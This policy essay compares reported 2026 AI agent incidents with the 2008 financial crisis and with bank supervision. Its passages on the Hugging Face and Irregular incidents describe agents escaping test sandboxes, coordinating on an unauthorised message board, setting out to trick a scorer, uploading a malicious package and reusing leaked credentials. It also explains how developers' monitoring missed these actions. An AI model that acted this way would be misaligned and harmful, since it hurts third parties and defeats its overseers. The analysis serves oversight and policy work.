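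Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the Irregular cases, which press reports had treated as a series of separate breakouts, came from one badly configured test. On that account, they reveal a problem with managing a supplier, whereas four developers losing control of four models would have been evidence of what models can do. Anyone counting failures should therefore be wary of treating the four disclosures as independent evidence.

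Still, the models had a weakness in common, not just the same tester. Anthropic and OpenAI had told their models that they had no internet access, and the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Their behaviour then differed. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, while Gemini and one of Anthropic's internal models stopped, but only after they had broken in.

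The direct harm was small, but the same arrangement could cause a more serious problem. If one of Irregular's tests understated how well models can hack, four developers might choose weak safeguards because of the same mistake. A supervisor comparing their reports would see that all four agreed and might be reassured. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, argues that testing contracts should cover the underlying infrastructure as well as each job, so that a customer could find out months later whether a faulty configuration had affected its own tests.

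### Agents acting on one another

AI agents increasingly exchange messages, files and instructions, so one agent's failure could cause another to fail. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the dangers into three kinds: agents with the same aim may fail to coordinate, agents with different aims may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. Testing each agent alone can miss all three.

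In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents talking in pairs and planted one doctored image in the memory of a single agent. The image made an agent misbehave and pass the image on, and it soon reached almost all of them. But every agent ran the same model, so an attack that worked on one would work on the rest.

There is little evidence from outside simulations. In UK AISI's July tests, an agent from one developer left an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub where anyone could find it. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol then reused the token while looking for a way into the test network. Nobody had asked the two agents to cooperate, and the tester had not expected them to. This is a single case of one agent exploiting another's mistake, and it falls well short of a chain of failures.

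### What would force an AI failure to spread

Bank losses spread because contracts force someone to pay. A bank that has lent to a failed borrower loses the money whatever it does next, and a nervous lender can demand more collateral the same day. No such contract makes one developer's model malfunction because another's has. A hospital can switch off a faulty model if staff can still treat patients without it.

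Automation is the closest equivalent. In one of the Anthropic incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public registry, thinking this was part of the exercise. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. One was an automatic scanner at a security company. Claude obtained the company's credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into the company's systems, although it had not set out to attack that company. The scanner was working as designed, so the attack could spread without anyone at the company making a mistake that day.

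Dependence on a model could have a similar effect. If a payment company cannot operate without a particular model, shutting down the model also stops the payments. One customer could switch to another developer, but thousands switching on the same morning might exceed the remaining developers' computing capacity. If several models share a flaw, an attacker can attack each model in turn without needing any of these links.

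A simple model borrowed from epidemiology shows where such an attack would stop. Let *c* be the number of other agents that a compromised agent contacts before someone stops it, and *s* the share of those contacts in which the attack succeeds. Each compromised agent then compromises, on average,

*R* = *c* × *s*

others. If *c* is 10 and *s* is 20%, *R* is 2, so the number of newly compromised agents doubles each round and passes 1,000 in the tenth. If a greater variety of models cuts *s* to 8%, *R* falls to 0.8 and the attack dies out after reaching about five agents on average, including the first. Stopping each agent after four contacts instead of ten has the same effect. Neither defence has to be perfect, as long as it brings *R* below 1.

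Using a variety of models helps less when they are similar underneath, and the research on shared errors suggests they often are. If the same attack works on all ten brands in a mixture, the mixture has the same *s* as a single brand. The gap between PaLM 2 and Claude 2 shows how much different defences can help, but customers usually can't tell whether two models' defences differ.

AI's clearest advantage over banking is that its faults can be repaired quickly. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct it for every customer at once, whereas no regulator could have repaired millions of bad mortgages overnight. Open-weight models lack this advantage because each user has to replace their own copy. A quick fix also may not undo the damage. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but staff then had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand.

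A firm also can't fix a fault until someone notices it. Lahav told Bloomberg that Irregular had solved its problem within a day, but Claude had been reaching real systems through Irregular's tests since January, and no one found out for six months.

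## Why warnings were or were not acted on

Finding a weakness prevents harm only if someone with the power to fix it acts. Before 2008, several well-placed people warned of the dangers that later brought down the banks, but officials mostly ignored or opposed them. In 2026, AI developers, their employees and their outside testers gave many warnings, with more mixed results.

### Warnings before the crisis

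In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the regulator of American futures markets, published a paper on whether over-the-counter derivatives needed more rules. The Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the SEC objected publicly the same day, and asked Congress to stop her. That September a hedge fund called Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed while holding derivatives with a face value of over $1 trillion, and 14 banks and securities firms put in $3.6 billion to save it. Although this had shown that the danger was real, Congress barred Born's agency a month later from making new derivatives rules for several months, and in 2000 it exempted most of the market indefinitely.

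Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, presented a paper to central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2005. He argued that investment managers earned a lot for beating their rivals and lost little if a rare disaster later wiped out the gains. This tempted them to take risks that rarely showed up in their results. A trader who insured others against disaster, for example, could report a value-at-risk of zero. Managers also had reason to copy one another, because those who lose money when everyone else does usually keep their jobs. Rajan warned that if banks kept enough of the risk, they might stop trusting one another when losses came, and lending between them could freeze, as it did two years later. At the conference, the former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers called the paper's premise "largely misguided".

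The Federal Reserve could have acted on mortgages without a new law, because since 1994 it had been able to ban unfair mortgage practices by any lender, bank or not. Around 2000 one of its governors, Edward Gramlich, suggested sending examiners into the consumer-lending companies that banks owned, but its chairman, Alan Greenspan, opposed the idea. The Federal Reserve did tighten its rules on high-cost loans in 2001, and its economists expected them to cover up to 38% of subprime loans, which went to people with poor credit. But lenders adjusted their terms to stay just outside the limits, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the rules covered about 1%. The Federal Reserve adopted broad rules in July 2008, after most subprime lending had stopped.

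In 2011 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office reported that the concerns Rajan raised as the IMF's chief economist had barely influenced its work, and that in the years before the crisis the IMF had praised the financial innovations that spread the risk. The evaluators blamed groupthink among IMF economists, who mostly shared the same training and assumed that a large rich country was unlikely to have a financial crisis. They also had little incentive to contradict their superiors or the governments of the biggest member countries.

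These officials had some reason to doubt the warnings. Other forecasters had predicted disasters that never arrived, and Rajan himself didn't predict when a crisis would come or that it would start with houses. But an official doesn't need to be confident in a warning to act on it. A rule that cuts the chance of a $3 trillion loss by one percentage point is worth up to $30 billion, and making lenders check borrowers' incomes would probably have cost less than that. Such a rule is still hard to adopt because lenders complain about it immediately and nobody sees the crisis it prevents.

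### Faith that the market would correct itself

Greenspan told Congress in October 2008 that he had expected lenders' self-interest to protect their shareholders, and that he was in "a state of shocked disbelief" that it had not. This belief explains the Federal Reserve's inaction better than a lack of authority or money does, because the Federal Reserve had legal authority over mortgages and more money than most regulators.

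The closest equivalent in AI is the Trump administration's view. In September 2026 President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". When he launched the White House accord with six technology companies, his vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for the companies as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and policing themselves.

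Several developers trust self-correction less than the government does. Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, and his accompanying essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", called for the industry to coordinate its pace and for international cooperation. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Employees at AI companies appealed separately in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The groupthink that the IMF's evaluators described depended on dissenters being few and easy to dismiss, and neither is true of AI.

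### Competition and the pauses of 2026

People who see a danger may still think they can't stop. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary during the crisis, recalled a dinner in June 2007 at which Charles Prince, the head of Citigroup, asked regulators whether they could order banks to take fewer risks. A few weeks later Prince told the *Financial Times* that as long as the music was playing, "you've got to get up and dance". Citigroup could have taken fewer risks on its own, but it would have lost business to its rivals.

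Anthropic gave a similar reason in February 2026 for dropping its unconditional pledge to pause. Semafor reported that under version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change has some logic, because a pause by one company does little good if a less careful rival takes its place, but it weakens the pledge most when competition is close.

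Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work later that year, after their models broke into outside systems or evaded their restrictions.

| What the company stopped | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some training of its latest models before release (August) | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until August 28 | GPT-6 Astra began its release on September 3 |
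| Anthropic: outside hacking tests and its riskier training tasks (summer) | Several weeks | Claude Opus 5.5 came out on September 22 |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models (September) | 11 days | Training resumed on October 1 |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Permanently | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17 |

The September pause was the broadest. OpenAI said it would also stop testing its most capable models and using them with tools. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). During that time, OpenAI had teams of AI agents probe its own defences, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. It then restarted training with internet access blocked. The company announced all this on October 23, more than three weeks after the restart, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes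 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that it was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the replacement arrived nearly two months later, days before Anthropic's stock market debut. By December, OpenAI had ended its training pauses and was selling a newer model.

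These pauses don't seem to have cost much. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its target, according to AWP's *OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. The article attributes much of the shortfall to a slow start for GPT-6.2. Shelving GPT-6.1 may have contributed by leaving OpenAI without a new flagship in October, but nobody has published evidence either way.

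Even if OpenAI had lost all its revenue for 11 days, which it did not, the cost would have been about $1.5 billion. The pause would have been worth that cost if it reduced the chance of a $3 trillion loss by one in 2,000. However, most of the benefit would go to other people, while OpenAI would bear the whole cost and might also lose customers to Anthropic. A company weighing only its own interests will therefore pause less than it should, even if its managers fully understand the danger.

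The companies decided when to stop, what counted as fixed and when to start again. METR and Redwood Research reported on October 22 that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several holes in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every hole affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters noted that neither organisation had verified the fixes.

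This is still a better record than most banks had. Goldman Sachs started cutting its mortgage exposure in December 2006, but largely by selling or hedging, which left other firms with the risk. An AI developer that pauses to repair its safeguards also protects outsiders. The 2026 pauses don't show whether a developer would stop for six months while a rival continued. The revised Anthropic policy suggests that Anthropic might not.

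### Lobbying and voters

The effect of lobbying is harder to separate from honest disagreement, because a regulator who already believes in light rules needs little persuading. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the financial sector reported spending $2.7 billion on federal lobbying between 1999 and 2008. Three IMF economists, Igan, Mishra and Tressel, found that lenders who lobbied on mortgage rules before the crisis also made riskier loans, and that their shares did worse during it. This is consistent with the riskiest lenders lobbying to keep rules light, but it doesn't show how many votes they changed.

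AI companies and their investors have spent heavily on politics too. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But unlike most lenders before 2008, some developers are asking for binding rules, and they also want to shape them.

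Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes Anthropic's draft bill, which would require large developers to test their models, report serious incidents and submit to regular outside review. It would also override some state laws on incident reports and outside evaluation. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. Only that department could try to stop a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from political harassment, which is a reasonable concern after 2026, but it would also slow down an official who was right about an urgent danger.

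Public opinion now pushes the other way. Crowell & Moring reported that 56% of voters in an exit poll at the November midterm elections called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The Democrats won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, widen incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help to build new models. She may go ahead without her Republican co-author. House members from both parties have also formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to investigate the causes of AI failures.

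Voters put no similar pressure on politicians over mortgage derivatives in 2006, when few had heard of them. Pressure from voters doesn't guarantee a law, because Trump can veto bills and Democratic leaders haven't agreed on how Congress should organise its work on AI. Voters who dislike a data centre next door may also have little interest in how developers test their models. Still, politicians now have something to gain from acting before a disaster.

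### What supervisors can make a company do

Many regulators before 2008 had too little power or too few people. The SEC's programme for the five big investment banks had both problems. It was voluntary, and *The New York Times* reported that the SEC had assigned just seven people to examine the banks' parent companies.

The White House accord gives the government even less authority over developers. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the companies' promises binding. Officials met the six signatories on December 3 to agree on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will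 "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. These are real steps, and public deadlines make inaction more embarrassing, but a company that missed a deadline would not be breaking the law.

The government forced an AI developer to act once in 2026, when the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend access to its newest models in June. It used export controls, which were written to keep sensitive goods from foreign rivals. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) notes that officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. It cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider regulation by presidential action less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. The episode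 shows that Washington will sometimes act against an AI company, but the government published no standard that Anthropic had failed or later met.

European supervisors have stronger powers, at least in law. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models.

| Body | What it can do to a developer | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's AI Office | Demand documents and access to models, require changes, withdraw a model from the market, fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover | More than 125 staff, who also promote AI and fund research |
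| CAISI (US) | Test models if the developer agrees | $10 million a year |
| UK AISI | Test models if the developer agrees | £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff |
| Federal Trade Commission (US) | Demand documents, sue over unfair or deceptive conduct | Roughly 1,100 staff for the whole economy |

An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Unlike CAISI, the FTC can compel answers. But its main power is to punish companies that mislead or harm consumers, so it has no obvious way to stop a developer that describes a dangerous model honestly and uses it only internally.

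Supervising all the frontier AI developers properly would not take many people. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 examiners working full-time on each of the eight largest American banking groups. At that rate, five AI developers would need 75 to 100. Paying them would be harder, because a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). CAISI's entire budget would hire about ten.

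### Remedies borrowed from finance

Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should supervise developers much as they supervise banks. A company would legally have to accept supervision before training a model above some amount of computing power. Public officials could then read internal documents, sit in on meetings, question staff at any level and see what the company was doing with unreleased models. They would start by spreading good practice between companies, and could later delay a release, demand changes or revoke a licence. Wills thinks supervision suits AI because nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules, and officials would learn as they went.

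Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has worked on AI governance, prefers a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under SEC supervision. Brokers must join and fund it. An AI version could pay market salaries and write rules faster than a government agency. A president would also find it harder to purge its board than to remove the heads of independent agencies, whom he can now dismiss at will.

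The idea spread quickly in 2026. Google proposed a version in June, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own in July. Later that month *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, reported that the administration was considering something similar. Thomas says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop that plan, under which the new body would report to the SEC. The plan was still only a proposal in December.

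Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all praised Hassabis's essay, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. A regulator that the industry likes will get better information and recruit more easily, but it may also be lenient, as has often happened in finance.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. The Office of Thrift Supervision, AIG's supervisor, got its funding from fees paid by the savings banks it oversaw, and it competed with other agencies for those banks. Washington Mutual's fees made up 12–15% of the office's revenue. The office found serious faults in the bank's mortgage lending year after year but rarely forced the bank to fix them. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history.

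Thomas anticipates the problem and would fund the new body through a levy on companies that sell computing power, so that no developer paid too large a share. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three, and a government supervisor could impose its own rule if the body failed to write a good one. These protections are sensible but have two weak points. Google both sells computing power and develops models, so the levy would not fully separate the companies that pay for the body from those it regulates. Thomas would also require most of the industry members to approve each new independent member, which would let developers veto the people meant to restrain them.

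A 2009 review commissioned by FINRA found that, between 2003 and 2005, the regulator's predecessor received credible tips from at least five sources that the financier Allen Stanford might be selling fraudulent certificates of deposit. It ignored them, partly because staff doubted they had authority over the product. Stanford's fraud eventually reached about $7 billion. An AI body could likewise ignore warnings about a dangerous use of models that its founding statute did not mention.

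*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) concludes that a self-regulatory body can do part of the job but cannot replace public oversight. Representative Pramila Jayapal would go much further. Under her framework, which she has not yet introduced as a bill, an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress and would have to renew it every ten years (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Executives would have to certify safety compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury.

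Direct supervision by officials also has a poor record. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Tarullo, who once oversaw bank regulation at the Federal Reserve, examines how the Fed handled Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in March 2023. The bank had quadrupled in size within a few years. Its deposits were 94% uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry, so nearly all its depositors had reason to run at the first sign of trouble. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds with an average duration of 6.2 years, so each one-point rise in interest rates cut the bonds' value by roughly 6%. Rates rose sharply in 2022, and the bank had given up its protection against such a rise. It also had no chief risk officer for most of its last year.

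Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had access to all of this, and their leaders were not hostile to regulation. The examiners focused more on whether the bank had good procedures for managing its cash than on whether it was running out of cash. When the bank failed its own liquidity test in July 2022, they seem to have accepted its explanation that the shortfall was merely "operational". The Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it collapsed, about three times as many as similar banks.

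Tarullo cautions against drawing too much from three bank failures in one spring, but he gives reasons to expect more. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an examiner is doing a good job, because the work is confidential and most risky banks survive most years. Agencies respond by giving examiners detailed procedures, which discourage them from using the judgement that makes supervision valuable. He concludes that supervision will fail badly from time to time even under leaders who believe in it. Leaders who don't believe in it will give it fewer staff. For example, the Federal Reserve announced in October 2025 that it would cut its supervision staff by 30%.

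Tarullo thinks bank examiners should protect the level of safety that capital and liquidity rules are meant to achieve, and watch for banks that meet the rules while defeating their purpose. AI supervisors have no comparable rule for how safe a model must be. The discretion that Wills values would therefore leave individual officials to decide how much risk the public should accept, often over the objections of a company with more expertise and a product ready to sell. Officials would find it easier to say no if the legislature had already set even a crude limit.

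Tarullo thinks AI may be the best hope for overcoming bank examiners' lack of time and expertise. It could read far more of a bank's records than any team of people. Supervisors of AI developers will probably need the same help, since a developer's agents can take more than a billion actions in a month. But if supervisors rely on the developers' own models, they may end up with the same blind spots they are supposed to find.

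## How fast failures have been detected and contained

Some failures will get past any supervisor, and the damage then depends on how soon someone notices and what they can do about it. Governments noticed the 2008 crisis late, but they had strong tools for stopping a panic. AI developers can switch off their own systems far faster than anyone could calm a bank run, but in 2026 they sometimes took months to learn that something had gone wrong.

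### What stopped the panic in 2008

A bank in trouble may be short of cash or short of capital, and the remedies differ. Suppose a bank owes $95 and has made loans that will bring in $100 if it can wait for the borrowers to pay. If its own lenders all want their money this week, it may have to sell the loans for $80, and it fails even though the loans were sound. A central bank can prevent this by acting as lender of last resort, which means lending the bank cash against those loans as collateral. But if so many borrowers default that the loans will bring in only $90, another loan leaves the bank just as insolvent. It then needs at least $5 of new capital from shareholders or the government.

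American authorities used both remedies and added guarantees, which removed lenders' reason to run. The Federal Reserve began lending to investment banks in March 2008 and buying commercial paper directly from companies in October. Its assets were about $900 billion before Lehman failed and more than $2 trillion by the end of the year. The Treasury guaranteed money market funds four days after Lehman's bankruptcy. In October the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, guaranteed new bank debt, and the Treasury committed $125 billion of capital to nine large banks. In May 2009, supervisors published stress tests showing that ten of the 19 largest banks needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital. Investors had feared a larger shortfall, and they supplied most of the capital.

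Officials improvised much of the 2008 response. Over a weekend in March, the New York Fed agreed to lend $29 billion against Bear Stearns's mortgage assets so that JPMorgan would buy the firm. Six months later officials spent another weekend looking for a buyer for Lehman, found none, and let it file for bankruptcy. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG $85 billion. Creditors could not predict each decision from the one before, and that uncertainty was itself a reason to pull their money out.

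Chatham House, a London research institute, argues that the 2008 rescue worked partly because governments could act through existing central banks, finance ministries and the G20. It also says experts understood how financial trouble spreads, but that seems overstated, since officials did not know who would lose money if Lehman failed.

Congress later required large banks to write "living wills", plans for their own orderly failure, and gave the FDIC power to wind down a failing financial group. These preparations helped, though less than their designers hoped. After depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day in March 2023, regulators closed it on the Friday and by Sunday had promised to repay every depositor in full. To do so, they had to invoke an exception to the normal deposit insurance limit, and the Federal Reserve created a new lending programme the same weekend.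 A week later the Swiss authorities set aside their prepared plan for Credit Suisse and arranged its sale to UBS.

### Near misses before the crash

Before 2008, the authorities had some practice at containing failures. When Long-Term Capital Management was close to collapse in 1998, New York Fed officials went through its books on a Sunday, and its creditors agreed on a rescue three days later. A presidential working group recommended in 1999 that hedge funds disclose more and that banks take more care in lending to them, but Congress did not pass the disclosure rules. The rescue encouraged the belief that a few banks could contain a failure with their own money, which was not possible in September 2008 because they had none to spare.

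In June 2007 Bear Stearns had to lend $1.6 billion to one of its two mortgage hedge funds, and both funds filed for bankruptcy at the end of July. That month Bernanke told Congress that estimates of losses on subprime loans ranged from $50 billion to $100 billion. The banking system could have absorbed losses of that size if everyone had known who would bear them. Because nobody knew, banks became wary of lending to one another within weeks. Bear Stearns itself collapsed in March 2008, eight months after its funds filed for bankruptcy.

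Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, got most of its funding from the money markets and could not replace it when those markets froze in August 2007. News that the Bank of England was supporting it leaked on September 13, and the next day depositors were queuing outside its branches. They had good reason to withdraw their money, because British deposit insurance covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90% of the next £33,000. The run ended after the government guaranteed the deposits on September 17.

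Britain's National Audit Office later found that a 2004 crisis exercise had shown officials that they lacked good tools for handling a failing bank, but that they had not treated the problem as urgent. The run on Northern Rock exposed the same problem, yet Parliament did not pass a permanent regime for failing banks until February 2009, five months after Lehman collapsed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

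The best-documented near miss in AI began during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability. Agents escaped the test environment onto the internet and, between July 11 and 13, 2026, broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research found in the agents' records. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

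The harm was limited. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to hacking tests. Agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

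Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an AI system for sorting security alerts had spotted the intrusion. Hugging Face knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were. OpenAI did not know either, and the next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had exposed OpenAI's data. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own internal systems on July 19. It linked that activity to the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20, after finding stolen credentials that matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced, and told the public on July 21.

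OpenAI had missed at least three earlier chances to stop the agents:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents in a hacking test and decided that the test could continue.
- On July 5 investigators found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed hacking tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the following day.

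OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm two weeks before the break-in, but staff misjudged how serious it was and failed to pass on what they knew. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not appreciate the significance of the message board, although another team had seen agents using one in May. Like the officials who rescued Long-Term Capital Management, they fixed the immediate problem and left the underlying danger in place.

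Outsiders have not been able to examine that judgement properly. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at July 7 to 13, which leaves out all three earlier warnings. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response from the review.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but an attack is easier to catch once it has been studied. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour in old records. A fairer test would be a kind of attack the monitors had not seen.

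### How long the other incidents took

According to California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, an agent escaped its restrictions during a training run on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot. The complaint says OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before staff stepped in. No court has tested these claims. If they are right, OpenAI had greatly improved its detection since July but was still slow to act. Its August report had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a serious alert.

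Anthropic found its incidents by searching old records. On July 31, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) reported the breaches of three organisations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) dates the earliest breach to April. The known harm included the malicious PyPI package. Meta and Google also had to review old tests after the faults at Irregular came to light.

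An incident involving the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, occurred on June 18, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September 10, 84 days later. In its complaint, California attributes incidents involving Australian government websites, among others, to OpenAI's agents. A delay like this is itself harmful because an organisation that doesn't know about an intrusion can't look for damage or change its passwords, and may delete the records an investigator would need.

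UK AISI, which had deliberately given agents internet access, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of the runs, or about 8%. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) identifies the models as Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8% rate is far higher than Irregular's figure of fewer than 1 in 10,000, but the two testers set different tasks and counted different things. The AISI figure is still useful because it includes the total number of runs, while most disclosures describe an incident without reporting how many runs went well.

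| Incident in 2026 | From event to detection | From event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, from July 11 | Hugging Face: 5 days at most; OpenAI: 9 days to make the link | Hugging Face: 5 days; OpenAI: 10 days |
| Anthropic, three organisations, earliest in April | About 3 to 4 months for the earliest | About 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth incident, January | At least 6 months | At least 7 months |
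| Australian Medicare portal, June 18 | No more than 84 days | 84 days, to the Australian government |
| UK AISI tests, July | Under 5 weeks | Under 5 weeks |
| OpenAI training run, September 20 | Minutes, then 2 hours to stop it | About 5 days |

IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the security company Manifold collected a larger sample of 59 public cases between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harm that their operators had not intended. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, and only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause. Manifold sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious. But the true median could well be longer than 70 days, since the sample leaves out incidents that have not been disclosed yet.

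Many incidents may not have been made public. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents, but had made only 27 public. Not all of these were successful attacks. According to Inc. Russia, the attorney general's office says that OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations and that some cases involved employees' personal data. OpenAI replied that it had investigated the Hugging Face attack thoroughly and that all large developers face the same risks.

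Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That number is a better measure of the backlog of investigations than of the harm, because some of the incidents may turn out to be harmless.

### What could stop a larger failure

Of these detection times, only the few minutes in September would have been short enough for an attack that spread by itself. In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Chatham House puts the worldwide cost at around $8 billion. An attack that doubles in size every day will be four times its original size if a defender takes two days to notice it, and 256 times if the defender takes eight.

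Once someone has noticed a failure, the most direct way to contain it is to shut the model down. This is quick when a single service is misbehaving and everyone knows where it runs, but it took longer in July. OpenAI began stopping the hacking tests soon after the alert of July 19, and by July 23 staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of models mainly responsible. On July 29 they shut down another version they had since found. OpenAI needed more than a week to be sure it had stopped one family of models inside its own company. In August it was still developing a tool that could halt every test of a given type at once.

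Defenders can also cancel the passwords and keys an agent has collected. Hugging Face did this during its own response, before OpenAI knew what had happened. But on July 19 agents running a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Cancelling most of the keys may therefore achieve very little.

Isolating a network stops agents from reaching new targets even if nobody knows which keys they hold. OpenAI cut off nearly all outside connections from its research systems on July 20, and accepted that this would slow research. The same precaution is more disruptive for a hospital. During the WannaCry attack, some uninfected British hospital trusts shut down their own systems because they had not received central advice early enough. The attack cost the health service £92 million.

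A developer cannot retrieve model weights once they have been copied to computers it does not control. OpenAI (2026) reported on July 28 that it had deactivated and encrypted the July model. It could move the model into restricted storage and delete the other copies because it controlled the computers they were on. If a thief or an AI agent had copied the weights to a private computer abroad, OpenAI would have had to find that computer and persuade somebody to seize it. A cloud company could close an account that was running a stolen model, but only if it knew the account was running one.

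### A lender of last resort for AI

Mehta's claim that AI has no lender of last resort is right for a system that has spread beyond its developer's control, but too pessimistic for a model that runs only on the developer's servers. The developer can correct that model or switch it off without waiting for legislation, whereas the $700 billion rescue in 2008 needed approval from Congress.

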